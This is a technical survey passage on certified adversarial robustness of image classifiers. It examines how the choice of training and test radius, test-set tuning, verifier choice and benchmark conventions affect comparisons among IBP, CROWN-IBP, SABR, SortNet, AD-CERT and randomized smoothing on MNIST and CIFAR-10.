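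These comparisons are imprecise because Zhang and colleagues used smaller networks than Gowal and colleagues' best one and verified them with IBP's own bounds instead of an exact solver. An exact solver would lower the 4.79% somewhat, but it would have to lower it by 1.78 points for IBP to match the method of Wong and colleagues. For the published network at 0.1, it lowered the verified error by 0.69 points, from 2.92% to 2.23%. A larger network would not obviously help either, because at 0.1 the best medium network did worse than the best small one (5.77% against 4.79%).

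One of the eight medium architectures is the same as the medium architecture of Gowal and colleagues, which Zhang and colleagues also trained at the larger radii, so a closer comparison is possible. Both error columns in the next table use IBP's own bounds.

| Test radius | Best of eight medium networks, trained at the test radius | Medium network of Gowal and colleagues' design | Its training radius |
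|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.77% | 3.20% | 0.2 |
| 0.2 | 7.56% | 5.84% | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | 10.43% | 9.51% | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 15.17% | 16.82% | 0.4 |

At a test radius of 0.1, the one network trained with the larger radius beats the other eight, including one that shares its architecture, by at least 2.57 points. The benefit shrinks as the test radius grows.

The last row works as a control because the training radius is 0.4 in both columns. The two sets of experiments also differ in batch size, learning rate and schedule, but worse settings are unlikely to explain the eight networks' poor results at 0.1, because the best of the eight is 1.65 points ahead at 0.4.

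Network size also affects the comparison. Gowal and colleagues could not scale the method of Wong and colleagues to their largest architecture, so only IBP benefited from the larger network. With the medium architecture and a training radius of 0.2, IBP's verified error at 0.1 is 3.20%, and attacks succeeded on 2.57% of the images. An exact solver would give an error between the two. The retrained baseline's 3.01% is also in this range, so it is unclear which method is better at 0.1 when the networks are of similar size.

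### How unequal training radii can reverse a ranking

Zhang and colleagues were mainly testing their own method, CROWN-IBP. It bounds the values inside the network with IBP, then works backwards from the output to bound the final scores by linear functions of the input. These bounds are much tighter than IBP's early in training. In most of their experiments, the loss gradually shifts from the tighter bounds to plain IBP bounds, so IBP can verify the finished network well.

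At a test radius of 0.1, the medium networks compare as follows:

| Training radius | IBP | CROWN-IBP | CROWN-IBP's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (best of eight) | 5.77% | 5.22% | 0.55 points |
| 0.2 (one architecture) | 3.20% | 2.64% | 0.56 points |

CROWN-IBP leads by almost the same amount in both rows. But comparing CROWN-IBP trained at 0.1 with IBP trained at 0.2 would make IBP look better by 2.02 points. The opposite pairing would give CROWN-IBP a lead of 3.13 points, more than five times its lead at equal training radii. All four verified errors are valid for a test radius of 0.1, so a reader could not detect the mismatch in training radii from the certificates alone.

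Zhang and colleagues avoided this by giving both methods the same training radius in each comparison. In their main MNIST results, with the largest architecture, CROWN-IBP lowered the verified error from 2.75% to 2.24% at radius 0.1 and from 8.47% to 7.02% at radius 0.3.

A larger training radius doesn't always help CROWN-IBP. At a test radius of 0.3, the best medium network trained at 0.3 had a verified error of 7.46%, compared with 8.54% for the medium network trained at 0.4. The 7.46% figure is the best of eight, so this is weak evidence that 0.3 is the better choice, but it shows that always training at 0.4 could put one method at a disadvantage.

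### Overfitting at small radii

Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of a larger training radius to overfitting, where a network fits its training images so closely that it does worse on new ones. At a training radius of 0.1, many CROWN-IBP networks had a verified error close to zero on the training images, and some reached exactly zero. This left almost nothing for training to improve, although the error on test images was still above 5%. Shi and colleagues also attributed the benefit to overfitting in a 2021 paper on faster certified training.

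To test this explanation, Zhang and colleagues kept the training radius equal to the test radius and added an ℓ1 penalty, a small cost proportional to the sum of the absolute weights. The results for one architecture were:

| Training and test radius | ℓ1 penalty | Verified error, training images | Verified error, test images | Natural error, test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | no | 0.01% | 5.63% | 1.05% |
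| 0.1 | yes | 0.98% | 3.60% | 1.30% |
| 0.2 | no | 1.40% | 6.06% | 1.09% |
| 0.2 | yes | 3.73% | 5.48% | 1.48% |

At a radius of 0.1, the penalty made the network worse on its training images but lowered the verified error on test images by 2.03 points, which is strong evidence of overfitting. Shorter schedules also helped at small radii, probably because training stopped before the network overfitted.

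The penalty's effect is consistent with the linear example, where a larger training radius also penalizes ‖w‖₁. Training at a larger radius may work better than adding the penalty. The CROWN-IBP network with Gowal and colleagues' medium design reached 2.64% when trained at a radius of 0.2, compared with 3.60% for the penalized network, though the two differ in architecture and other settings.

Overfitting also explains why Wong and colleagues' method did not benefit from a larger training radius. Zhang and colleagues measured the size of one layer's weights as the radius rose from 0 to 0.3. With CROWN-IBP, the weights kept growing. With Wong and colleagues' method, they did not grow, and they began to shrink at a radius of about 0.2, roughly when the verified error started to climb. The method seems to restrain the weights by itself. This prevents overfitting at 0.1 but leaves the network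 unable to fit the data at 0.3, where the retrained network misclassifies 13.52% of unaltered digits. A larger training radius would only restrain the network further.

Equal training radii are not automatically fairer, because requiring both methods to train at 0.1 would rule out a remedy for overfitting that IBP needs and the other method doesn't. With the ℓ1 penalty used against overfitting instead, CROWN-IBP's 3.60% at 0.1 is about level with the 3.67% that Wong and colleagues published. The comparison at equal radii measures only how well each method works without help from the training radius.

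### Choosing the best radius on the test set

The published numbers are less trustworthy if Gowal and colleagues chose the training radii on test data. Researchers normally make such choices on validation images, which they keep out of both training and the final test. If they use the test images instead, they are likely to pick a network that was partly lucky on those images, and its score will be slightly too high.

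The evidence suggests that they did use the test set. The table lists the training radius with the lowest verified error, and its errors are for all 10,000 test images. Their appendix does not mention a separate selection step. In one version of the appendix, which accompanies the same MNIST results, they say they trained on both the training and the validation images, which would have left only the test set for comparing the four radii.

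They also tried two final values of κ for IBP, 0 and 0.5, and used the better result. With three architectures and four training radii, IBP could have had up to 24 candidates for each test radius. The method of Wong and colleagues had eight, from two architectures and four radii.

The resulting bias is probably small. For a verified error of 2.23% on 10,000 images, the standard error from the choice of test images is about 0.15 points. If 24 networks were equally good and their errors varied independently by this amount, the one with the lowest measured error would look about 0.3 points better than it was, on average. The networks are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same ones, which reduces the effect. The baseline was also selected, from eight candidates, which gives it an expected advantage of about 0.2 points.

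Selection therefore can't account for an 18.87-point lead at 0.3, and it probably accounts for little of the 0.78-point lead at 0.1. But it could easily determine which method scores higher when two are a tenth of a point apart, which is common on MNIST at 0.1.

### Ten percent above the test radius on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10 the mismatch is much smaller but easy to miss. Gowal and colleagues write in their main text that they trained and tested at the same radius, 2/255 or 8/255, and their results table repeats this. In the appendix, they write that for IBP they set the training radius 10% higher than the target on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, so the actual training radii were 2.2/255 and 8.8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.011 on SVHN.

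Zhang and colleagues note that the paper had not mentioned this explicitly, and they adopt the same factor of 1.1. They state their training radii beside the test radii:

| Test radius | Training radius | IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: verified error | CROWN-IBP: natural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2.2/255 | 55.19% | 46.03% | 28.48% |
| 8/255 | 8.8/255 | 70.81% | 66.94% | 54.02% |
| 16/255 | 17.6/255 | 78.12% | 76.80% | 66.06% |

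In the last row, CROWN-IBP's verified error at 16/255 is lower than the 78.22% that Wong and colleagues reported at 8/255, so the gap would be at least as large if both were tested at the same radius.

The extra 10% seems to have a modest effect. Zhang and colleagues also trained eight medium CIFAR-10 networks at exactly the test radius, again including one with Gowal and colleagues' medium architecture:

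| Test radius | Method | Best of eight, trained at the test radius | Medium network, trained 10% higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | IBP | 55.47% | 53.68% | 1.79 points |
| 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 49.28% | 49.57% | −0.29 points |
| 8/255 | IBP | 72.18% | 71.98% | 0.20 points |
| 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 70.51% | 68.94% | 1.57 points |

The networks in the last error column also trained for 3,200 epochs (passes through the training images) instead of 200, which probably explains some of their advantage. The radius alone is therefore unlikely to lower the error by much more than a point or two.

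That is still enough to matter in close comparisons. Gowal and colleagues report a verified error on SVHN of 37.60% for IBP and 37.96% for the method of Wong and colleagues. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP has 49.98% and the other method 49.96%. The appendix mentions the 10% increase only for IBP, and the retrained baseline seems to have used the unmodified radii. It is therefore unclear which method would be ahead if both had the same choice of radii.

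The paper omitted a loss term as well as the training radius. Zhang and colleagues learned from Gowal and colleagues that the IBP network for 8/255 had needed an additional loss on adversarial examples. Without it, the verified error was 72.91% instead of 67.96%. This difference of 4.95 points is probably far larger than the effect of the omitted 10% increase in training radius. The well-known certified accuracy of 32.04% at 8/255 is therefore a result for IBP combined with adversarial training, while plain IBP reached 27.09%.

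### Smaller boxes and larger attacks

Some later methods use more than one radius in the same loss. SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, propagates a box smaller than the test ball. It first searches the full ball for a harmful perturbation, then places a small box around that point, shifted if necessary to stay inside the ball. The loss uses IBP bounds for the small box.

The ratio of the small box's radius to the full ball's is a setting, which on CIFAR-10 is 0.1 at a test radius of 2/255 and 0.7 at 8/255, so the boxes have radii of 0.2/255 and 5.6/255. A smaller box gives tighter bounds and restrains the network less, which tends to raise natural accuracy. But the loss no longer forces the IBP bounds for the whole ball to be tight, so IBP alone may fail to certify an image even when the network is robust there. Researchers therefore need a stronger, slower verifier to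 get the benefit.

Verification still covers the full ball, so training on the small box does not weaken the guarantee. If this training left the network fragile elsewhere in the ball, certified accuracy would fall.

Other methods, such as IBP-R, CC-IBP and MTL-IBP, search for adversarial examples beyond the test radius and combine the loss on those examples with IBP bounds. CC-IBP mixes the scores for the attacked image with the worst-case scores before computing the loss, while MTL-IBP takes a weighted sum of the two losses. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, these methods use an attack radius of about twice the test radius but compute the IBP bounds at the test radius.

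The larger attack radius makes the network robust to stronger perturbations without constraining it as severely as IBP bounds at that radius would, though it usually lowers natural accuracy somewhat. Because such methods use separate radii for the attack and the bounds, a single "training radius" in a results table is not enough to reproduce the network.

### When a different training radius is unfair

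The training radius can legitimately be tuned, like the learning rate, and can differ between methods, as long as every method in the comparison gets similar tuning and all the finished networks are tested at the same radius. Gowal and colleagues met this standard on MNIST by trying four training radii for each method, although they probably chose among them using test data. They did not meet it on CIFAR-10 if only IBP was trained with the extra 10% in radius.

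Mao and colleagues continue this practice in their benchmark. For MNIST, they train a set of methods at radius 0.2 and test them at 0.1, so the larger training radius does not in itself favour any of them, though it could still suit some better than others.

A baseline is at a disadvantage when its training radius is fixed and the new method's is not. Suppose a new method has a verified error of 4% on MNIST at radius 0.1. It would seem to improve on IBP by 1.77 points if compared with the best medium IBP network trained at 0.1, which has an error of 5.77%. But it would be 0.8 points worse than a medium IBP network trained at 0.2. A researcher might choose the network trained at 0.1 in good faith, since using equal radii for training and testing seems neutral.

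Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper carries a related risk, because the score depends on how that paper's authors tuned the baseline. The scores at least refer to the same guarantee if the test radii really match.

The radii did not match in one comparison. In a 2018 paper on an early form of interval training, Mirman and colleagues reported a verified error of 47.8% on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.007. Gowal and colleagues first treated this radius as 1.785/255, slightly less than 2/255. They later confirmed with Mirman and colleagues that the radius applied after normalization, which made it roughly 0.5/255 in pixel space. They moved the results to an appendix and grouped them by the converted radius.

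Zhang and colleagues mistakenly list Mirman and colleagues' 47.8% verified error among the best published results at 2/255, only 1.77 points behind CROWN-IBP's 46.03%. At a true radius of about 2/255, the best network of Mirman and colleagues had a verified error of more than 64%, so the real gap between the older method and CROWN-IBP was about 18 points.

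## How the test radius decides which method looks best

A method's rank at 2/255 on CIFAR-10 is a poor guide to its rank at 8/255. At 2/255, the best single network of Wong and colleagues has a verified error of 46.11%, which is 3.87 points lower than the 49.98% of the interval bound propagation (IBP) network of Gowal and colleagues. At 8/255, the IBP network has the lower error, at 67.96% compared with 78.22%, a difference of 10.26 points.

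IBP's lead at 8/255 is more secure than the competing method's lead at 2/255. When Gowal and colleagues retrained the competing method on their own architectures, its error was 49.96% at 2/255, a tie with IBP, and 79.21% at 8/255, more than 11 points behind. The cascades of Wong and colleagues do better than their single networks, with verified errors of 36.41% at 2/255 and 70.95% at 8/255. This widens their lead at 2/255 to 13.57 points but still leaves them 2.99 points behind IBP at 8/255.

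### Six methods at two radii

*Certified Training* (Müller, Eckert and colleagues, 2022) introduced SABR, which propagates a small box around an adversarial example, and compared it with published results for other methods. COLT combines adversarial search with bounds like those of Wong and Kolter. IBP-R adds a mild IBP-based penalty to adversarial training. SortNet is a Lipschitz-constrained network for the ℓ∞ norm. The table is sorted by certified accuracy at 2/255.

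| Method | Natural accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Natural accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SABR | 79.24% | 62.84% | 52.38% | 35.13% |
| IBP-R | 78.19% | 61.97% | 51.43% | 27.87% |
| COLT | 78.4% | 60.5% | 51.7% | 27.5% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| IBP | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |

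Eight of the 15 pairs among the six methods change order between the two radii. SABR leads SortNet by 5.90 points at 2/255 and trails it by 5.26 at 8/255. COLT and IBP-R are within 2.4 points of SABR at the smaller radius but more than seven points behind at the larger one. COLT beats IBP by 7.65 points at 2/255 and loses to it by 7.47 at 8/255.

Müller and colleagues took the best published result for each method on any architecture, and the original papers used different verifiers, so this isn't a controlled experiment. One of the eight reversals, between CROWN-IBP and IBP, involves gaps of less than two points and could easily be due to differences in architecture or verifier. In the other seven, the gap is more than 3.5 points at both radii.

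SortNet's advantage is also specific to one setting. SABR leads on TinyImageNet at 1/255 (20.46% against 18.18%) and very slightly on MNIST at 0.1. The two tie at 93.40% on MNIST at 0.3.

### The strongest methods of 2025 and 2026

The results of newer methods differ much more at 2/255 than at 8/255. The next table shows the comparison by Melis and colleagues, who developed AD-CERT. AD-CERT trains a network with IBP bounds and also trains it to match the output of an adversarially trained "teacher" network. CC-Dist, from *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), matches the teacher's internal features instead. TAPS trains the first part of a network with IBP and the rest on adversarial examples, and STAPS does the same with SABR's small boxes. The figures for IBP, SABR, TAPS/STAPS and MTL-IBP come from the 2025 benchmark by Mao and colleagues, who retuned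 these older methods.

| Method | Natural accuracy, 2/255 | Certified accuracy, 2/255 | Natural accuracy, 8/255 | Certified accuracy, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 55.13% | 35.52% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| TAPS/STAPS (better of the two) | 77.05% | 64.21% | 49.96% | 35.25% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
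| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |

Excluding SortNet, certified accuracy varies across methods by 9.09 points at 2/255 but by only 0.59 at 8/255. Plain IBP, the oldest method in the table, is last at 2/255 but ahead of TAPS/STAPS at 8/255. SortNet rises from second-to-last at 2/255 to first at 8/255, where it is 4.55 points ahead of AD-CERT.

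The order of the other six methods at 8/255 means very little. Melis and colleagues report AD-CERT again in a separate comparison with the same settings, where it has 35.60% instead of 35.84%. That 0.24-point difference is not much smaller than AD-CERT's 0.32-point lead over CC-Dist.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, reached a similar result by giving each method the same amount of tuning. They tried 300 configurations of IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP at each radius and looked for the networks that no other network beat on both natural and certified accuracy. At 2/255, only SABR and MTL-IBP produced such networks. At 8/255, all four methods did, and IBP and CROWN-IBP had the best certified accuracy among networks with high natural accuracy. They conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled.

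Their experiments also give a reason to distrust small gaps at either radius. Like much of the field, they tuned on the test set. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 tuning on separate validation images, the results were worse in every case, so scores from test-set tuning are too high.

### Why loose bounds do well at large radii

IBP treats the values in a layer as if they could vary independently. Suppose two neurons both hold the input x, and the next layer computes x − 0.5x from them. The true output is 0.5x, which a perturbation of size ε can change by at most 0.5ε. IBP's bound is 1.5ε because it also covers the impossible case where one neuron rises while the other falls. If the network computed 0.5x in a single neuron, IBP would give the exact bound of 0.5ε.

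IBP training therefore favours networks in which neurons rarely cancel one another. It also favours networks with few unstable ReLUs, which are those that the bounds can't prove to be on or off for the whole box. This makes the bounds tight, but it limits what the network can compute. Müller and colleagues measured the effect at 2/255:

| Training method | Unstable ReLUs | ReLUs active on unaltered images |
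|---|---|---|
| IBP | 1.18% | 26.2% |
| SABR | 3.67% | 35.9% |
| Adversarial training | 65.5% | 36.5% |

At a small radius much of this restriction is unnecessary, and it lowers natural accuracy, the share of unaltered images classified correctly. In the six-method table, IBP's natural accuracy at 2/255 is 11 to 12 points lower than that of SABR, COLT and IBP-R. At 8/255 the difference is only 2.5 to 3.5 points, because robustness to such large perturbations requires a heavily restricted network whatever the training method.

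Larger radii also force the bounds to become tight. Müller and colleagues found that most linear layers widen a box by a factor of between 10 and 100, and that in trained networks the final box grows faster than the radius. A network trained at 8/255 can have a low loss only if it keeps this growth in check. The results of Gowal and colleagues show how much slack remains after training:

| Radius | Verified error from IBP's own bounds | Verified error from an exact solver | Difference |
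|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 55.88% | 49.98% | 5.90 points |
| 8/255 | 68.44% | 67.96% | 0.48 points |

COLT and IBP-R restrict the network less than IBP does, so they have higher natural accuracy at 8/255, but they can certify a much smaller share of the images they classify correctly. Their certified accuracy is about 24 points below their natural accuracy, compared with 14 points for IBP.

SABR does well at both radii because it can use relatively small boxes at 2/255 and larger ones at 8/255. Smaller boxes help only up to a point, and only with a good verifier. As Müller and colleagues shrank the boxes, the accuracy certified by IBP's own bounds fell quickly. With a verifier that splits the problem into cases by whether each unstable ReLU is on or off, certified accuracy first rose and then fell.

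SortNet needs no such bounds, because its architecture limits how fast the scores can change. That limit is also a strong restriction, which may be why its natural accuracy at 2/255 is almost as low as IBP's.

The method of Wong and colleagues uses tighter bounds than IBP, but this does not make it better at every radius. Its bounds are loose because of unstable ReLUs. If the input to a ReLU lies between −r and r, the method allows outputs of up to r/2 when the input is 0, although the true output there is 0. The number of unstable ReLUs and the size of r both grow with the test radius, so the bounds are nearly exact at a small radius and looser at a large one. The training penalty also grows with the radius. In a two-layer network, it is the radius ε times a sum of absolute weights, so for the same weights it is four times as strong at 8/255 as at 2/255. Wong and colleagues report that many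 weights and filters in their networks become exactly zero.

Tight bounds can also be harder to train with. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021), in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, trained the same MNIST network with different bounds and tested it at 0.3:

| Bounds used in training | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| IBP | 86.8% |
| hBox (always tighter than IBP) | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the shift to IBP bounds | 75.4% |
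| CROWN | 70.2% |
| Wong and Kolter's | 69.8% |

They prove that if training always found the best possible weights, bounds that are always tighter could never give a worse result, so the problem must be in the training. They found that hBox, CROWN and this version of CROWN-IBP have discontinuous losses, so a tiny change in the weights can make the loss jump. Other tight bounds are too sensitive to changes in the weights, which also makes good weights hard to find. However, this experiment used a large radius, and the ranking may differ at a small one.

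### Adversarial and certified training over many radii

*How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues, 2023) compares adversarial training with four kinds of certified training. Its CIFAR-10 experiments used ℓ∞ radii from 1/255 to 8/255 and ℓ2 radii from 9/255 to 72/255, with separate networks trained for each radius. These networks were all based on the same small residual network from Wong and colleagues, with batch normalization added for Fast-IBP.

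"Robust error" here means the share of test images that a network misclassifies under AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks. It is a lower bound on the true error, unlike verified error, which is an upper bound. Fast-IBP in the table is the 2021 version of IBP by Shi and colleagues, which needs less training.

| Radius | Adversarial training | Wong and colleagues' method | CROWN-IBP | IBP | Fast-IBP |
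|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 2/255 | 37.8% | 42.7% | 49.8% | 52.6% | 47.6% |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 50.6% | 60.9% | 64.0% | 61.4% | 58.5% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 69.8% | 77.5% | 67.3% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| ℓ2, 9/255 | 21.7% | 23.3% | 52.1% | 45.7% | 66.1% |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | 29.8% | 44.7% | 78.0% | 68.0% | 84.9% |
| ℓ2, 72/255 | 38.6% | 63.0% | 90.0% | 77.2% | 90.0% |

In the ℓ∞ norm, Wong and colleagues' method is the best of the four certified methods at 2/255 and the worst at 8/255. This comparison uses a shared basic design and a different measure from the published certificates, and it supports the reversal seen there. Linear interpolation using the results at 4/255 suggests that Fast-IBP overtakes Wong and colleagues' method at about 3.3/255 and that ordinary IBP does so at about 4.3/255. If 4/255 were the standard radius, the two older methods would look about equally good.

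In the ℓ2 norm, by contrast, the same method is the best of the four at all three radii in the table, and it leads IBP by more than 23 points at 36/255. Fast-IBP, one of the two best methods at 8/255 in ℓ∞, is the worst at 36/255 in ℓ2. At 72/255, both Fast-IBP and CROWN-IBP are no better than guessing among ten classes.

Adversarial training has the lowest error at every radius in the table except 8/255 in ℓ∞. In ℓ2, its advantage over the best certified method grows from 1.6 points at 9/255 to 24.4 points at 72/255. On MNIST in ℓ∞, adversarial training has lower error than ordinary IBP at 0.1 (2.1% against 2.6%) but more than twice IBP's error at 0.4 (32.1% against 14.7%).

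Ranking the methods by certified accuracy would give a very different order, because verifiers can rarely prove anything about adversarially trained networks. The study by De Bartolomeis and colleagues therefore measures how much robustness under attack one gives up to get a certificate, not which method has the highest certified accuracy.

### Papers that emphasize one radius

A paper's summary may leave out a radius that its full results include. In their introduction, Gowal and colleagues list their main improvements on MNIST at 0.1 and 0.3 and on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. They omit CIFAR-10 at 2/255, which they later report as the only combination where IBP does worse than the method of Wong and colleagues. Someone who reads only the introduction would learn of the 10.26-point gain but not the 3.87-point deficit.

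A paper can also rank a method first by excluding one that scores higher. Müller and colleagues conclude that SABR outperforms all existing certified training methods on all common benchmarks, but in their own results SortNet has higher natural and certified accuracy at 8/255. The conclusion is correct only because they class SortNet as an architecture, not a training method. Similarly, AD-CERT is the best method at 8/255 only among ReLU networks, a restriction that Melis and colleagues state clearly.

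*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* omits CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from a table comparing its improvements with those of earlier work, on the grounds that Lipschitz-based methods are the "unquestioned state-of-the-art" there. The omission is reasonable, but it leaves only radii of 1/255 and 2/255 in the table, where ReLU networks trained with IBP-based methods do best.

If a paper reports results at only one radius, its ranking of methods applies only at that radius. A paper that introduced COLT with results at 2/255 alone could correctly report a large improvement over IBP, but readers could not tell from those results that the order reverses at 8/255.

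### The best noise level at each radius

Tables for randomized smoothing often cover many radii, but a single row can combine several networks. More noise allows larger radii but makes images harder to recognize, so each radius has its own best noise level σ. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show what happens when one picks the best network for each column:

| Noise level σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
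|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 15% | 12% |
| Best in each column | 67% | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% | 15% | 12% |

No single network has all the scores in the last row. The network that reaches 12% at radius 3.0 has 44% accuracy at radius 0, not 67%, and is 11 points below the best network at radius 0.5. The network with σ = 0.25 has the highest accuracy at small radii but certifies nothing at radius 1.0, because the largest radius it can certify with 100,000 noisy copies of each input is about 0.95.

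The combined row would describe a real system only if its operator knew the size of each perturbation in advance and could choose the noise level to match. It still shows someone who needs a guarantee at one fixed radius what the method can achieve there. Comparing the whole row with a single Lipschitz-constrained network puts that network at an unfair disadvantage.

Testing one smoothed network at more radii takes almost no extra computation, because the same noisy copies give a certified radius for each image. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* uses 10,000 copies and σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and reports certified accuracy only at 0.25. With that many copies and a 0.1% chance of error, the largest possible radius is about 0.80, so the same data could have given certified accuracy at 0.5 and 0.75.

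### Comparing scores at unequal radii

Scores at the Lipschitz radius 36/255 (0.141) and the smoothing radius 0.25 are not directly comparable, but they sometimes allow a firm conclusion.

A network's certified accuracy at a given radius is a lower bound on its certified accuracy at any smaller radius in the same norm and on the same pixel scale. Suppose network A has certified accuracy a at radius 0.141, and network B has certified accuracy b at 0.25.

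- If b is at least a, then B is at least as good as A at 0.141, at 0.25 and at every radius in between. At any of these radii, B's score is at least b and A's is at most a.
- If b is less than a, the two scores do not settle which network is better. B might score much higher at 0.141, and A might score much lower at 0.25.

A network's score at a radius of 36/255 gives only an upper bound on its score at 0.25. If every image it certifies at 36/255 had a largest certified radius of 0.2, its score at 0.25 would be zero.

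The comparison between the best Lipschitz-constrained network of Hu and colleagues (81.7% at 36/255, or 0.141) and the best smoothed network of Salman and colleagues (81% at 0.25) is uncertain. Under the rule, we know only that the smoothed network is at most 0.7 points behind at any radius from 0.141 to 0.25. The Lipschitz-constrained network has 68.6% at 72/255, or 0.282, so its certified accuracy at 0.25 is between 68.6% and 81.7%. At that radius, the smoothed network could be anywhere from 0.7 points behind to 12.4 points ahead.

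MNIST has a clearer example, where AD-CERT's network has a certified accuracy of 93.98% at a radius of 0.3 and the 2018 network of Raghunathan and colleagues has 65% at 0.1. Certified accuracy can't increase with the radius, so AD-CERT's network is better at every radius from 0.1 to 0.3. This rule can't rank it against Wong and Kolter's network, which has 94.18% at 0.1. AD-CERT's network is probably better at that radius too, since it would need to gain only slightly more than 0.2 points when the radius drops from 0.3 to 0.1, but that is a guess.

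These inferences need extra care when a method uses a separate network for each radius. AD-CERT's 8/255 network has a certified accuracy of 35.84% at that radius, so its certified accuracy at 2/255 must lie between 35.84% and its natural accuracy of 53.69%. The 65.08% in the 2/255 column belongs to another network, whose certified accuracy at 8/255 could be anything from zero to 65.08%.

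## What benchmarks and software specify about the radius

Public benchmarks for robust image classifiers fix the norm and the test radius, but they are less consistent about the pixel scale, clipping to the valid pixel range, and the training radius. These often depend on a few lines of code that don't appear in the paper.

### CTBENCH

The benchmark of Mao and colleagues has five settings, all in the ℓ∞ norm, with radii of 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and 1/255 on TinyImageNet. All five use the same seven-layer network design. The benchmark does not preprocess MNIST images, but it normalizes CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet images with each dataset's mean and standard deviation. It does not fix the training radius, which Mao and colleagues double in one setting and tune in another.

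They define a perturbation only by ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, without specifying whether ε applies before or after normalization. Their scores suggest that it applies before. Their IBP networks have a natural accuracy of 67.49% at 2/255 and 48.51% at 8/255, close to the 70.16% and 49.49% of Gowal and colleagues, who measured ε in pixel space. If the larger radius applied to normalized images, natural accuracy at 8/255 should have been nearer 70%. The scores don't indicate whether the perturbation ball is restricted to pixel values between 0 and 1.

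The benchmark also fixes the verifier, which matters as much as the radius for some methods. This table gives the certified accuracy of three CIFAR-10 networks at 2/255 with different verifiers. MN-BaB is a complete verifier, which means it would settle every image given unlimited time, but here it was limited to 1,000 seconds per image.

| Training method | IBP bounds | CROWN-IBP bounds | MN-BaB |
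|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 54.22% | 54.57% | 55.99% |
| SABR | 12.12% | 44.79% | 63.61% |
| MTL-IBP | 0.62% | 23.31% | 64.41% |

The best network in the table appears to have little or no certified robustness when evaluated with IBP's own bounds. The choice between two strong verifiers hardly matters, though. Mao and colleagues compared the complete verifiers MN-BaB and OVAL on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, and the two disagreed on 15 images at radius 2/255 and 9 at 8/255.

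The current instructions for the benchmark's code, also by Mao and colleagues, replace MN-BaB with α,β-CROWN. Each setting has its own configuration file that sets the test radius. A user who skips α,β-CROWN and relies on faster bounds must instead type the radius as a decimal, such as 0.00784313725 for 2/255.

The user selects the network and the configuration file separately, so they could accidentally test an 8/255 network at 2/255. The certificates would be valid for 2/255, but the score would be too high if reported at 8/255. For the IBP network, the error could add at most 13.2 points, the gap between its natural and certified accuracy.

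### RobustBench

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) ranks classifiers by accuracy under attack, not by certificates. It uses an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 and an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and an ℓ∞ radius of 4/255 for ImageNet. These radii come from earlier work, where they were meant to be small enough that no perturbation within them would change an image's true label.

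RobustBench and CTBENCH share only one setting, CIFAR-10 at 8/255 in ℓ∞, and even there they can rank networks in opposite orders. Mao and colleagues trained one network with EDAC, an adversarial training method, and another with SABR. At this radius, the EDAC network has 42.48% accuracy under attack and the SABR network has 36.11%, but the SABR network's certified accuracy is 35.34%, while the EDAC network's is roughly zero.

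RobustBench does more than CTBENCH to prevent mistakes with the pixel scale. Its evaluation function takes a model, the name of a dataset and the name of a threat model (the norm and radius of the attack). The example call has no argument for a mean or standard deviation. The benchmark supplies images with values from 0 to 1, so any normalization has to happen inside the model. The organizers also run the standard attack independently of submitters, so a submitter's own conversion error doesn't affect the score.

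Croce and colleagues want each threat model to match the one used in training, but certified training often departs from this. They also exclude randomized classifiers, so randomized smoothing cannot appear on the leaderboard, although the leaderboard's ℓ2 radius of 0.5 is one of the usual radii for smoothing.

### The SoK leaderboard and VNN-COMP

The survey *SoK: Certified Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, by Li, Xie and Li (2023), came with a benchmark of deterministic and randomized certificates. Mao and colleagues consider the benchmark outdated. Its best certified accuracies are 89% on MNIST at radius 0.3 and 51% on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, while later methods exceed 93% and 62%, respectively.

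A leaderboard that collects published scores can sort them by dataset, norm and stated radius, but it carries over any mistake about the scale. Such a mistake placed the result of Mirman and colleagues among those at 2/255.

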